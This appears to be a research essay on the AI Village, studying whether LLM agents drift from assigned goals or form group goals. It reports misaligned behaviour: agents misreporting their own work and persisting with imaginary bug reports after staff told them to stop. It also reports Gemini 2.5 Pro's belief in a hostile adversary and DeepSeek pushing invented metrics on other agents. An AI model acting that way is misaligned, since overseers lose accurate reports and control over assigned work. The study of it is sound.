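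One of the Gemini agents concluded that more documentation of friction would be "a waste of time". According to AI Digest's summary, the agents changed course sharply. By the next day, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working on its status page, and Gemini 3 Pro had written a "User Guide to a Stable Reality", whose laws included "The environment is stable. We are clumsy." Kozobarich and Horwitz give a slightly different account, in which Gemini 3 Pro did not accept Binksmith's word and first asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs.

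The speed of the change suggests that neither agent valued the record of bugs for its own sake. They recorded bugs because they believed the bugs were real, and stopped when they no longer believed this. An agent attached to the record could have looked for another reason to continue it, as o3 did with the Environment Matrix.

But a similar message from the same person had failed in September. In December, the person named the two models and cited many hours of observation, which may have made the message harder to dismiss. The belief may also have had less support than in September, when a whole team was collecting evidence for it. Or the results may have differed only because different models were present.

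The belief lasted much longer than the activity. Kozobarich and Horwitz found that Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded the correction in its memory as "The Great Misinterpretation", while Gemini 3 Pro, in its own memory, credited the correction to its own testing and left Binksmith out. In a chess tournament that probably followed the correction, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported "game-breaking bugs" to the help desk and withdrew when staff suggested that it do its best with workarounds.

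In March 2026, one agent wrote a "Friction Analysis Report" about conflicts between the agents' changes to shared files. It did so during AI Digest's *Discuss, debate, and act on your views* (2026), a goal about AI companies and the Pentagon. The conflicts were real, so the report isn't clearly a relapse. Gemini 2.5 Pro's manifesto about a hostile adversary, which led to the rescue in June, was a clear relapse.

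Staff stopped the December detour on its second day, and the debate week ended while the other detour was still under way, so both could have lasted longer.

### Whether Gemini 2.5 Pro's problems compounded

In the summer of 2026, AI Digest published a guest post whose title calls Gemini 2.5 Pro a case study of "Compounding Misalignment". Misalignment here means a model pursuing something other than what people intended. In August, AI Village staff compared the Village with an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the website Hugging Face. They wrote that, according to deeper analysis, a state of despair had pushed Gemini into misalignment.

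Gemini's language escalated over time, as would be expected if each problem made the next one worse. In July 2025 it complained of a broken environment. By February 2026 Kozobarich and Horwitz were quoting it on "systemic hostility". By June it believed it had irrefutable proof of a "hostile, intelligent adversary" in the system, according to AI Village's account of the rescue. Its memory file, in which it logged misclicks as faults, is a plausible cause of the escalation.

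The later record looks more like relapse than steady growth. According to AI Digest's profile, Gemini reported in November 2026 that a website's search and filters were "completely broken", then conceded that its testing method was flawed. Gemini had returned to ordinary complaints about software, without the adversary. It is unclear whether this is because the June correction partly held or because the agent had a different job by then.

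Despair is also hard to establish as the cause. In the same post, staff note that Gemini gets tangled up in easy tasks as well as hard ones. They have not seen the Village's agents turn to desperate strategies when given practically impossible goals, such as reducing global poverty. They suggest this is because nobody rewards or selects the agents for success, and the agents probably know it. The Gemini case also involves only one copy of one model.

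Staff name DeepSeek-V3.2 as the other notable case of drift. It tries to recruit other agents to its own schemes when it should be working on the assigned goal. After the rescue, for example, it pushed its own made-up performance metric on the recovering Gemini, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to go along. A group-level goal could start this way, but the other agents would have to adopt the scheme and keep it going without DeepSeek.

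### Drift in controlled experiments

Researchers have reproduced some of these routes in controlled experiments. Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024, so the models' scores are mainly of historical interest, but the experiments on what causes drift are still useful. Each model managed a simulated investment fund and had one goal, either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No stock served both goals, so every purchase showed which goal the agent was following.

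The main score for drift was:

GD = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that fit its assigned goal. The subscript b marks a baseline run without pressure, and e marks the run under test. An agent that invests 80 per cent of its budget in fitting stocks in the baseline and 60 per cent under test scores 0.2. If the share rises under test, the score is zero.

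In one set of runs, agents were told either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. For 30 simulated quarters, they received news articles and emails that pressed them towards the other goal but never instructed them to switch. When the prompt simply stated the goal, final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Drift nearly disappeared when the researchers added that this was the agent's "one and only goal". The Village's software also repeats the goal in every prompt, but goals such as "Reduce global poverty as much as you can" leave much more room for interpretation.

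Another set of runs resembles the first route in the Village, where a subgoal displaces the assigned goal. The prompt told the agent to pursue profit temporarily, as a step towards lower emissions, and then to switch back. Most models drifted more when the profit phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but it often failed to sell the ones it already had after the longest phase, when it also faced pressure from emails and articles. Models generally drifted more by failing to drop the old activity than by making wrong new decisions.

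To find the cause, Arike and colleagues altered the agents' histories:

- They replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift mostly fell well below its original level, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause.
- They replaced the agent's own past replies with random text. The more such replies there were, the more the agents failed, which suggests that they were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations with the original drift weren't statistically significant.
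- They deleted the history but left the portfolio in place. Longer profit phases then no longer produced more drift.

The last result is the most relevant to the Village, where the software regularly clears an agent's recent history but keeps its memory file. If agents drift by copying their own past behavior, clearing the history should interrupt the drift, unless the memory file carries the old activity forward, as it would if it contained a "State of the Platform" report.

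Agents can also inherit drift from one another. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, put newer models into the same simulation, with ten runs per experiment. Their score describes the fund's holdings at a given moment:

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (amount in stocks that fit the goal − amount in stocks that don't) / total budget

A fund with 75 per cent in the right stocks and 25 per cent in the wrong ones scores 0.25. Because the score depends on the current holdings, an agent that corrects itself can return to a score of zero.

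Drift stayed near zero in all the newer models during 30 quarters under pressure. The researchers then had GPT-4o mini, which did drift, run the fund for 30 quarters. A newer model received its full record and ran the fund for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had drifted little on their own, generally increased the drift. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before answering did better, but they often identified the right goal without fully returning to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

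When Menon and colleagues added a long temporary phase with the opposite goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. Most of the other models invested new money correctly but kept the wrong stocks they had inherited. Similarly, a new agent in the Village may maintain a shared document simply because it is there. AI Village staff reported in August that agents also write onboarding guides for agents that haven't arrived yet, so one generation's preoccupations can pass directly to the next.

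An agent's own record can have a similar effect. In another test, the researchers let a model maximise profit for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in its prompt to minimising emissions without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Agents in the Village get more help, because staff announce each new goal in the chat and often suggest that the agents update their notes.

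How reliably a model obeyed its prompt over a user's conflicting request was only weakly related to how well it resisted drift. Qwen3-235B, for example, usually obeyed the prompt in a direct test but still inherited drift easily.

The results also depended heavily on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered well after inheriting GPT-4o mini's record. Menon and colleagues ran each of those experiments only five times. In the stock-market test of inherited pressure, every model took over from the same drifted run, so its peculiarities may have affected the exact scores. The agents also had only two goals to choose between. These experiments make inherited drift a credible explanation for some of what happened in the Village, but they do not show how common it was there.

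### Newer models and the group's part in drift

AI Village's review reports that GPT-5.2 has not abandoned goals for spreadsheets or invented resources, as o3 did, and that agents from late 2025 generally stay on task longer and tend to be more truthful. If a new model behaves better in the same Village, with the same kind of goals and alongside some of the same agents, much of the earlier drift came from the older models.

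The improvement may not be complete. Gemini 3 Pro persisted through setbacks but still helped classify imaginary bugs in December. In the August post, staff recall that during an election in January 2026 "all the GPT agents" went off to run an infrastructure team. That presumably included GPT-5.2, which had joined by the end of 2025.

In the same post, staff write that many agents have drifted, but that they have not seen agents leave a stated goal to pursue instrumental goals for the collective. They add that further inspection of the dataset may reveal this pattern.

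The debate week is perhaps the closest to a counterexample. Several agents worked together on bug reports after staff had told them to stop. This could be seen as an instrumental goal for the group, since a working platform would have helped every agent with every future goal. But a false belief that Gemini 2.5 Pro had held for months, and that its colleagues accepted, explains the same events. It also explains why several agents reported the same faults in August, before the debate that agents later abandoned.

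The personality-test week of 22–26 September 2025 fits none of the four routes well. According to AI Digest's timeline, the agents took the tests and then, on their own, started a joint work of fiction, "AI Village Chronicles", with characters based on their results. No false belief was involved, and staff had asked only for the tests. The story could be a self-generated goal that several agents shared, or a natural use of the results by agents that had finished the assignment and still had hours to fill. The memory files for the following week, when staff had assigned something else, would show whether anyone kept writing.

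## What the agents did when told to choose their own goals

According to AI Digest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still sorting chapters of the story "AI Village Chronicles" into folders two weeks after the personality tests. By then, staff had told the agents to choose their own goals for the week.

The free weeks show more directly what the agents choose to do, because they have no assigned goal to drift from. But staff suggestions, old notes and each model's habits can still explain a choice. Kozobarich writes that the agents get to choose their own goals every few weeks. The table lists the main free periods on AI Digest's timeline and its later pages. From April 2026, the free periods applied only to #rest, the chat room for agents outside the small group of leading models.

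| Dates | What staff told the agents | What the agents did | Alone or together | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–15 May 2025 | Do whatever you'd like | Wrote a long story, then planned a party for 100 people | Together | The party, as the next assigned goal |
| 19–25 June 2025 | Do whatever you like | Played chess, set up a rota of leaders, planned a web tool | Mostly together | Probably nothing |
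| 16–17 July 2025 | Do whatever you prefer, such as reading the Village's history | Corrected shirt sizes, played a role-playing game | Both | The shops |
| 13–15 August 2025 | Do as you please; think of goals that need human helpers | Planned the Global Data Mosaic | Together | o3's interest in a table of browser settings |
| 25–29 August 2025 | Pursue whatever you'd like to | Played games, wrote a newsletter, recorded bugs | Mostly alone, except for the bugs | The bug reports |
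| 6–10 October 2025 | No documents or bug reports; don't all pick the same goal | Made art, a NASA bot, a news digest and an archive of papers | Mostly alone | o3's work on the bot |
| 8–12 December 2025 | Pick something entirely new; try to empty your inbox | Wrote to people, cleared inboxes, built dashboards | Mostly alone | Unclear |
| 16–20 February 2026 | Pick something new; don't "sleep, wait, or monitor" | Wrote essays and a handbook, built the Village Event Log | Both | Several public websites |
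| 2–24 April 2026 (#rest) | Pick your own goal | Played a role-playing game | Together | Unclear |
| 26–29 May 2026 (#rest) | Probably to pick their own goals | Wrote poems, essays and a joint paper | Both | Claude Opus 4.5's text fragments |
| 1–5 June 2026 (#rest) | Unclear | Wrote fragments, and commented on them | Mostly alone | A few more fragments |

Staff also gave the agents a few free days just before the April 2026 fundraiser. From July, each agent had its own assigned goal. AI Digest reports that on 5 November Binksmith announced a short break between goals for the following week.

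### How the invitations shaped the choices

In October 2025, staff barred documents and bug reports and told the agents that there was "a whole Internet out there". Most of them then worked on material from outside the Village. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 compared online courses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to build a news tool but settled for a digest made by hand. Staff also advised the agents not to all choose the same goal, which is enough to explain why no large joint project appeared. On the third day, Binksmith reminded the agents to concentrate on their own goals and stop waiting around.

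o3's NASA bot outlasted the invitation. The next week, when staff had asked each agent to build a personal website, o3 was still fixing the bot as well as its site, according to AI Digest's timeline. This looks like a small self-generated goal that persisted under a different assignment, but it was o3's alone.

In December, staff suggested that the agents clear their inboxes as a "side-quest", since people had written to some of them. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 made this their main work and built elaborate systems for managing their contacts. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to correspond with people about philosophy, which may also have started from the unanswered emails. AI Digest counts all four as having chosen their own goals, but staff's passing suggestion could explain each choice. DeepSeek-V3.2 built a dashboard after discovering that software could read the Village's data directly,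 and that choice is harder to attribute to the suggestion.

Visitors had a similar influence while the chat was open. In July 2025, customers told the agents that most of their T-shirts came in only one size, and a viewer suggested the role-playing game. The agents acted on both, although staff had told them they could ignore suggestions. o3 ran the game, in which the other agents played characters who broke into a company to stop an AI from stealing the Village's profits (AI Digest).

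In the February message, staff instead emphasized that the agents should keep "performing actions" on whatever they chose. A new agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, arrived on the third day and wrote 52 essays about the problems of AI collectives. AI Digest's summary attributes all 52 to one day, but its other summary of that week, *Pick your own goal (agents bid 3.7 Sonnet farewell)* (2026), lists 24 on the agent's first day and 28 on its second. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a handbook for the Village that reached 46 sections and about 16,500 lines.

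Writing is an easy way to obey an instruction not to wait, because an agent can always start another essay, while a project that needs other people may stop at once. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to email 34 volunteers from a park clean-up that week but found that it had no contact list. Several new models had also joined since December, so the change in wording may explain only part of the increase in output.

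### The story and the party for 100 people

The four agents of May 2025 changed plans quickly. Just after the first fundraiser, they began planning "One-Million-Reach". On 12 May, the first day of their holiday, o3 organised a hunt for odd Wikipedia articles. The hunt lasted about twelve minutes, and o3 then proposed that the agents write a story one sentence at a time. When Binksmith asked the next day what they were doing, they had reached sentence 154.

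Binksmith then passed on some goals that viewers had suggested. According to AI Digest, these included a website about AI safety, playing Pokémon, interactive fiction, and his favourite, a physical event for 100 people. On 14 May the agents decided to write an interactive story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. Both parts had been on his list, but the agents combined them and reused ideas from their earlier story, such as "Prismatic Governance", so the plan was partly their own.

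On 15 May, staff made the plan the agents' assigned goal. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) reproduces Binksmith's message telling the agents that he had updated their goal on the website and asking whether they wanted any edits. The agents worked on the goal for five weeks, but because it had been assigned, this doesn't show that they would have kept to it by themselves.

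The group also kept its goal when its members changed. GPT-4.1 left on 22 May, and Claude Opus 4 replaced its successor, o4-mini, a day later. Opus had not helped choose the goal, but when a slide turned out to be missing text during the performance, it rewrote the slide while the audience waited. Staff gave every newcomer the same goal, which is a simpler explanation for this continuity than the idea that the goal belonged to the group.

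The agents needed a lot of help to finish. They spent weeks on venues that required permits or cost too much, including one that quoted $7,500 to $15,500, and wasted hours on the invented contact list. On 10 June Binksmith told them to pick a public park, skip the permit and focus on attendance. They chose Dolores Park for 18 June, and Larissa Schiavo volunteered to run the event. The audience voted at each branch of the story and chose an ending in which the public rises against a futuristic government. The summary puts attendance at about 25, while AI Digest's *Village blog* gives 23.

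The free week that followed is better evidence of what the agents wanted, because the assignment was over. They tried to book Dolores Park again, for an event on 29 June, but couldn't log in to the booking site. When the help desk hadn't replied for more than a day, they turned to planning a web tool (AI Digest). Their interest in events seems to have lasted a few days beyond the assignment, unless a visitor suggested the second event. But the interest wasn't strong, since they gave up over a missing password after working around far worse obstacles while the event was their assigned goal.

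### The Global Data Mosaic

In August 2025 the agents again started a joint project from a staff suggestion, but this time staff didn't adopt the project. On 13 August Binksmith told the agents they would soon be able to ask people to do things in the physical world, and suggested they think of a next goal that would use this ability. o3 proposed a photographic scavenger hunt, Claude Opus 4 a physical time capsule and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a cookbook. They settled on a "One Photo Challenge", in which people would each send one photograph in response to a prompt and the agents would arrange the photographs into visual essays.

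By the next day the plan had grown into the Global Data Mosaic. Participants would send a photograph of a place with readings of its temperature, noise and air quality. o3 made the submission form. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote documentation and code to process the submissions, and designed a dashboard to display them. Claude Opus 4 built another dashboard to monitor the project, and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to write some scripts.

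Nobody had assigned these roles, but they fitted together. While only o3 could open the form, the others tested four different links and kept working on their own parts. They later worked out that only Claude 3.7 Sonnet could type in the form because it was using a different version of Firefox (AI Digest). The agents handled this obstacle fairly well for a group that often blamed broken software without checking.

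The agents announced a launch date of 20 August. On 18 August staff told them to complete as many games as they could, and AI Digest's account of that week doesn't mention a launch. The project's main legacy may have been a distraction, the missing Environment Matrix. This probably began when o3, while investigating the form, reportedly made an "environment matrix" of the agents' browsers, though o3 may only have told the others that it had made one.

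The agents worked on the party for five weeks after staff adopted it, but work on the Mosaic ended within days once staff set a different goal. This is consistent with the agents' joint projects depending on staff to keep them going. Two cases can't establish that, especially since the Mosaic had no usable form for most participants, while the party had a fixed date and a volunteer. Still, there is no record of an agent asking to continue the Mosaic or working on it during the games week.

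### The Village Event Log

Building the Village Event Log in February 2026 is the strongest candidate for a shared goal that the agents generated themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 started the log on 19 February, the fourth day of the free week, as a list of events in the Village's history. More than a dozen agents joined in, and the log had 487 entries by the end of the next day.

Staff had asked the agents to think about what they would "each like to work on" and hadn't suggested a joint project. The request was similar to those in October and December, but it left out October's advice against choosing the same goal. Staff may have prompted the agents to think about history, though, by announcing in their opening message that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the longest-serving agent, would retire that week after 928 hours in the Village. On the first day, one agent began a "Time Capsule" of the Village's past,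 and others helped fill it with more than 50 documents.

#### How a dozen agents edited one file

The log was a single file on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. If two agents changed the same part at once, GitHub couldn't combine their versions automatically, and somebody would have to reconcile them. Two agents might also give different events the same number.

The agents solved this by reserving ID numbers in the chat. An agent would claim a range with a message such as "IDs 437-445 are mine, stand by", then download the latest version of the file, add its entries, upload it and tell the others it had finished. The agents looked for events with the tool that searches old chat transcripts, and they searched different periods. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, researched Days 57 to 78.

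Some of the periods the agents covered overlapped. Claude Opus 4.6 covered Days 165 to 248, which included all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's period, Days 188 to 220. The agents later had to remove duplicate entries. But this was much better than on 17 February, when about nine agents all set out to write the same piece of web code and produced competing versions. The shared file may have forced them to coordinate, since conflicting edits were obvious as soon as an agent tried to upload a change.

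Some agents also helped others get their work seen. GitHub had hidden the accounts of GPT-5.2 and the second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 from the public, so anyone who hadn't logged in couldn't see the changes they proposed. Other agents copied those changes and submitted them from their own accounts.

Both of AI Digest's summaries give the log 55 entries at the start and 487 at the end, but they differ on the stages between. In the main summary, the log grew from 276 entries to 413 on 19 February. In the other, it had 93 entries at the end of that day and 276 the next morning, although the Village was closed overnight. That summary also quotes an agent announcing a total of 162 on 20 February. The rise from 276 to 487 may therefore cover only part of the sprint. The file's history on GitHub should show when each entry was added.

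#### How they corrected the dates

Many early entries in the log were dated January 2025, before the Village existed, and 84 per cent of the dates were labelled approximate. The agents collected more than 100 reliable dates from the headings of old transcripts and worked out that day numbers count every calendar day from 2 April 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the transcripts and this rule to correct the log, and the agents declared it 100 per cent accurate.

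The rule only converts a day number into a date, so if an agent had recorded an event under the wrong day, the log would now show a precise but wrong date. GPT-5.2 soon found 34 entries with conflicting dates, including discussions of the June party that the log dated before the party. The agents fixed these too. They also found that the log's website, the Village Chronicle, was displaying an old copy of the file, and the second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 fixed the site within a minute.

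An entry with a correct date can still be false, because the agents took many entries from chat transcripts, in which agents had often misreported their own work.

#### Whether the log was the group's goal

Staff invited the agents to choose a goal, but no instruction explains why so many chose to work on the log. Several seem to have cared about the state of the log and found their own ways to improve it, rather than simply helping Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek-V3.2 worked on the dates, GPT-5.2 looked for contradictions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had written 28 essays the day before, spent part of 20 February correcting entries.

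The agents' behaviour fits most of Bratman's conditions for a shared intention. They announced what they were doing, adjusted their plans to one another and helped those that GitHub had blocked. It is less clear whether each would have stopped if the others had. Claude Opus 4.6 started the log alone and might well have finished it alone, given how much it produced on other projects.

List and Pettit's standard is harder to meet. The agents used the file, the date rule and an automatic checker to keep a common view of the facts, and they updated that view when GPT-5.2 found errors. But they didn't adopt any procedure for agreeing on what the log was for or whether to continue it.

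The agents rushed to add entries and constantly announced totals, and one celebrated an "incredible collective archival surge". Wanting mainly to see the total rise would explain this, but not the hours they spent on dates or their removal of duplicates, which lowers the total. A desire for an accurate history would explain that work better, and so would an ordinary habit of tidying data, which many of the models could have had separately.

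A more serious problem is that the agents worked on the log for only two days. The sprint ended with the free week, and they had no competing assignment during it. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly took part because it was trying to build an email tool. GPT-5.2 made time to help it by suggesting another way to set up the tool and testing the commands. The agents probably shared an intention to build a good record of the Village during those two days. To count as a lasting group-level goal, that intention would have to reappear in their work after staff assigned them something else.

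GitHub's records can show whether several agents added or corrected entries in the log in the weeks that followed. In May, Claude Opus 4.6 built a new "Village Timeline" covering 25 goals and 422 days. This suggests that agents may have stopped maintaining the log, since an agent still working on it would have had less reason to start another one.

### What staff told the #rest room

The goals that agents pursued in May and June 2026 are harder to interpret because it isn't certain that the agents chose them freely. In the week of 18 May, both rooms were assigned to make videos, according to AI Digest's *Run Your Own Youtube Channel!* (2026). On 26 May, staff announced the goal "Finetune your leader!" and divided the agents between two rooms, #best and #rest. Their message gave instructions only for the leading models, in #best. According to a Claude-written summary in AI Digest's *Finetune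 your leader!* (2026), everyone in #rest was told to pick their own goal. That is plausible, since staff had given the room the same instruction in April.

The 1 June message in AI Digest's *Follow your leader!* (2026) likewise gives instructions to #best but not to #rest. This time the summary doesn't include what #rest was meant to do either. The agents in #rest may have received a separate message or continued their projects from the week before.

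The following week's record gives some support for a separate message. On 8 June staff published a goal for #best alone, but according to the summary in AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), they told #rest to "Surprise each other!" If staff sent that instruction separately, they could have done the same on 1 June. A researcher could check this in the Village's dataset, which records the room of each message. For now, the work of 26–29 May was probably an invited choice, the work of 1–5 June may have been one, and the surprises of 8–13 June were an assignment that left the agents a lot of freedom.

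#### How independent the choices were

In May, the agents in #rest wrote poems and essays, made games and studied their own memories. Claude Opus 4.6 said that sixteen agents had independently chosen creative expression, but they could read one another's plans, and at least one changed its choice to resemble the others. Claude Haiku 4.5 first proposed an analysis of the Village, then withdrew it in the chat, saying it wanted to "match the spirit of your projects".

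The same objection applies to the agents' "empty quadrant theorem", the claim that a record can't be both easy to understand and fully "alive". Four agents reported finding it separately, each by a different method: measurements, a map of the agent's memoirs, philosophical fragments and interactive pieces. Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued that several instruments wouldn't all show the same gap unless it was real. But all four agents were Claude models, shared a chat room, and had just finished an assigned goal called "Improve your memory!". Claude Sonnet 4.5's measurements were scores for how legible and how alive its accounts of one moment were, which are very different from physical measurements.

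Eight agents turned the idea into a joint 10,362-word paper. When they couldn't publish it from the shared repository without an administrator, Claude Opus 4.6 created a new repository and published it there. As with the Event Log, the agents worked around an obstacle to something they had chosen to do. The paper is weaker evidence of a group-level goal than the Event Log, because the work lasted at most a few days and this was the only recorded obstacle.

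Other projects involved only two agents. GPT-5.4 made a program that generated weather forecasts for imaginary places, then designed a way for other programs to use the forecasts. Within nine minutes, Gemini 3.1 Pro had connected them to its own economy game.

### Claude Opus 4.5's 850,000 fragments

Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest output of any agent in these weeks. It wrote short philosophical texts, which it called fragments, and stored them on GitHub. The number of fragments rose gradually at first and then enormously.

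| Date (2026) | Fragment number reached |
|---|---|
| 29 May | about 335 |
| 1 June | 1,000 |
| 2 June | 340,000 |
| 4 June | 655,000 |
| 5 June | 850,000, according to the summary |
| 8 June | 845,044 |

The last two rows conflict. The true total was probably about 845,000, because the number on the later, individually dated fragment is more reliable. The June summary also describes the practice as months old, although the May summary places the agent at fragment 45 in the last week of May.

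On 5 June the agent produced about 200,000 fragments in a four-hour session, or nearly 14 a second. At that rate it must have generated them in bulk with a script, and AI Digest's summary refers to "batch fills". The agent may have composed many of the first thousand fragments itself, but, as with the ClawPrint comments, the total is weak evidence of how much it cared about the activity.

Claude Opus 4.5's habit of running up numbers explains the volume better than anything in #rest does. In April's role-playing game, it accumulated 6.8 million damage points. The next goal was to build an interactive world, and Binksmith asked the agents to "keep adding and expanding more and more for the entire week!" Claude Opus 4.5 increased the number of hidden "secrets" in its world from 165 to 600,000 in two days (AI Digest).

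Staff's request in April may have strengthened the habit. If Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in its memory file that expansion was good, the note would still have been there in June. But the model was already accumulating damage points before the request, so staff didn't create the habit.

The other agents paid attention to the fragments. Claude Opus 4.6 made pages about the milestones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out a counting error, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote scripts to monitor the rate of production. DeepSeek-V3.2 also developed a theory of "non-sequential generation patterns" from what turned out to be ordinary batches. This attention may have encouraged Claude Opus 4.5 to continue, but there's no report of another agent contributing fragments, whereas a dozen agents had written entries for the Event Log.

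The fragments nearly stopped when #rest got a new instruction. On 8 June, Claude Opus 4.5 was told to surprise the others. It hid a riddle in fragment 845,001, wrote 43 more fragments and fell silent until the next day. The other agents decided that the silence was deliberate, and it may have been meant as a surprise. Either way, Opus 4.5 had produced 200,000 fragments on the Friday and produced 44 on the Monday, which is hard to reconcile with a strong goal of making as many fragments as possible.

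Agents have produced comparable amounts under assigned goals. AI Digest's *Compete to be the best AI Assistant!* (2026) reports that by the end of June, Claude Opus 4.7 had written 1,000 essays and newer agents in #rest had compiled an encyclopedia of 800 proverbs. By November, after four months on individual goals, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had made 122,729 web pages about animal welfare and GLM-5.2 had recorded 81,364 "patterns" about AI wellbeing. Agents therefore commonly produce very large amounts when they have a repeatable task and plenty of time, so the amount is weak evidence of who chose the task.

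### Why so many projects were about the Village

The Event Log, the handbook, the Time Capsule and the essays on AI collectives were all about the Village itself. One agent remarked in June on "432 days of the village becoming its own subject". In February the agents also made a directory of their websites and a graph of who had worked with whom. In May, Claude Opus 4.6 made a set of tarot cards, a quiz and a text adventure from the Village's history.

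The simplest reason the agents often choose the Village as their subject is that it supplies most of what they read, including their own notes, the recent chat and old transcripts. People could email them other ideas, but staff write in AI Village's *Why subscribe?* that the agents are usually too absorbed in their work to read or act on incoming email.

Staff have also prompted the agents several times to think about themselves and the Village. In July 2025 they suggested reading the Village's history. In February 2026 they told the agents about a colleague's retirement, and eight agents responded with essays, handbook sections and farewell messages. Before the free week in May, the agents' assigned goal was to improve their memories. Claude Haiku 4.5 then spent much of the free week testing which parts of an agent's notes survive when the agent condenses them. It may have been continuing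 the assignment rather than acting out of curiosity about itself.

Projects that depend on outsiders are harder to finish. Haiku 4.5 also tried to organise a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Staff rejected several of its requests to contact people, then told it that the workshop wasn't feasible after it had reached some speakers. It turned instead to seven meditations on what persists in its memory. The approval rule can't explain the Event Log, because staff introduced the approval tool only in April. But the agents' hidden GitHub accounts and missing contact lists were already making outside work difficult in February.

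In October 2025, when staff mentioned the whole internet, most agents chose subjects outside the Village. Claude Opus 4.1 was an exception and produced a retrospective of the Village's first 190 days. If the agents had a strong common interest in the Village, it should have appeared even when staff pointed them elsewhere. The comparison is rough because the Village had a shorter history and fewer agents then, but it suggests that an invitation can easily change which subjects agents choose. In April 2026, with no such encouragement on record, the agents in #rest spent weeks on a role-playing game.

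The summaries may also exaggerate the pattern because they rely heavily on the chat, where agents discuss shared projects at length. GPT-5 spent part of the February week on a tool for checking calendar files, but AI Digest's account mentions it in only a few words.

In June, while the agents in #best ran a showcase for people in San Francisco, those in #rest published 253 web pages about its progress. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did something more useful when two spam messages appeared on the display that visitors would see. It was following #best through the history search, and the agent responsible for removing the messages had paused, so Gemini found the access key and hid them itself.

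## Goals set by an elected leader and by a leader the agents trained

In a free week, agents that want different things can pursue them separately. Twice in 2026, staff removed that option without choosing a goal themselves. In January they told the agents to elect a leader who would choose the week's goal, and in May they told four agents to train a leader who would choose the next goal. Each group then needed a way to turn many preferences into one goal, which is close to what List and Pettit look for in a group agent.

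Staff also gave every agent a reason to work on the leader's goal regardless of what the agent thought of that goal, so their joint work is weak evidence of a shared aim. More useful evidence comes from how each group reached its decision and what the agents did when the work failed or the leader was absent.

According to AI Digest, the agents had already set up a rota of leaders on their own initiative during the free week of June 2025.

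### The election of January 2026

Binksmith announced the goal on Monday 5 January: "Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!" Several Claude and Gemini models proposed rules and platforms, and GPT-5 made a timetable with a ballot on Google Forms. AI Digest reports that the agents waited for the form until well past a 10:35 deadline, but GPT-5 never published it. At 11:25, almost an hour and a half into a four-hour day, they voted in the chat instead.

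The agents used approval voting, in which each voter can approve as many candidates as it likes and the candidate with the most approvals wins. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied with nine approvals each. The agents quickly held a runoff, which DeepSeek won by seven votes to one.

The tie probably means that nearly every voter approved of all three. Only eight agents voted for a candidate in the runoff, and nine voted in a second election that Friday, so there can't have been many more than nine voters on the Monday. If so, the approvals show whom the agents would accept, but not whom they preferred. When the runoff made them choose one candidate, a large majority chose the same one. They may already have preferred that candidate, but later voters in a chat vote can see the earlier votes, so some may just have joined the winning side.

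The agents also voted for a leader rather than a goal. After the runoff, DeepSeek chose to make an interactive fiction game, a story in which the reader decides what happens next. The chat log should show whether DeepSeek had proposed the game in its platform. If it had, the seven votes were partly votes for the game; otherwise, DeepSeek alone chose it.

DeepSeek's own tastes could explain the choice. AI Digest's profile of the agent, *DeepSeek News Wire*, includes worksheet answers that list "collaborative creative projects" and tools for other AIs among its interests. The answers were apparently written months after the election. A text game also suits an agent that can't process images.

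### Four attempts to repair the game

The agents had a version of the game by the end of Monday, but it was full of errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gathered the files into one archive on Tuesday and accidentally made it private. Once the others could open it, they found duplicate scenes, missing text and broken links. On Thursday, after four rounds of fixes, they produced a version they all accepted.

| Round | What the agents repaired | What they then found |
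|---|---|---|
| 1 | A missing scene | New links that led nowhere |
| 2 | The dead-end links | Ending scenes that no longer worked |
| 3 | The ending scenes | Backup files and edit history left in the archive |
| 4 | The contents of the archive | No further faults |

More than one agent reported no broken links, and each time the next agent found a serious fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent a whole day trying to package an archive, and its sessions ended early nine times. The agents couldn't write to the shared repository, so they published the game through a public Google Drive link about half an hour before their deadline.

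The agents kept to the goal when the work failed. In the debate week of September 2025, the agents had abandoned their assignment over supposed faults, but this time they dealt with real ones and found another way to publish when the planned one didn't work. But the leader's goal was in effect their assigned goal for the week, so one would expect persistence from agents that follow instructions and have become better at staying on task.

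Staff recalled the GPT agents leaving to run infrastructure during one election. If it was this election, the agents may not have stayed with the game. But AI Digest's summary credits GPT-5.2 with scripts for checking the game, which may be the work staff remembered as infrastructure. If the GPT agents did leave, a sizeable part of the group stopped following the leader, and there's no report that DeepSeek called them back.

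### The second vote and what deference explains

On the Tuesday, the goal displayed to the agents still read "Elect a village leader", and some wondered whether they had to vote again. GPT-5.1 ruled that DeepSeek's term lasted a week. Nobody had given GPT-5.1 that authority, but its interpretation was consistent with the staff's wording and the others accepted it.

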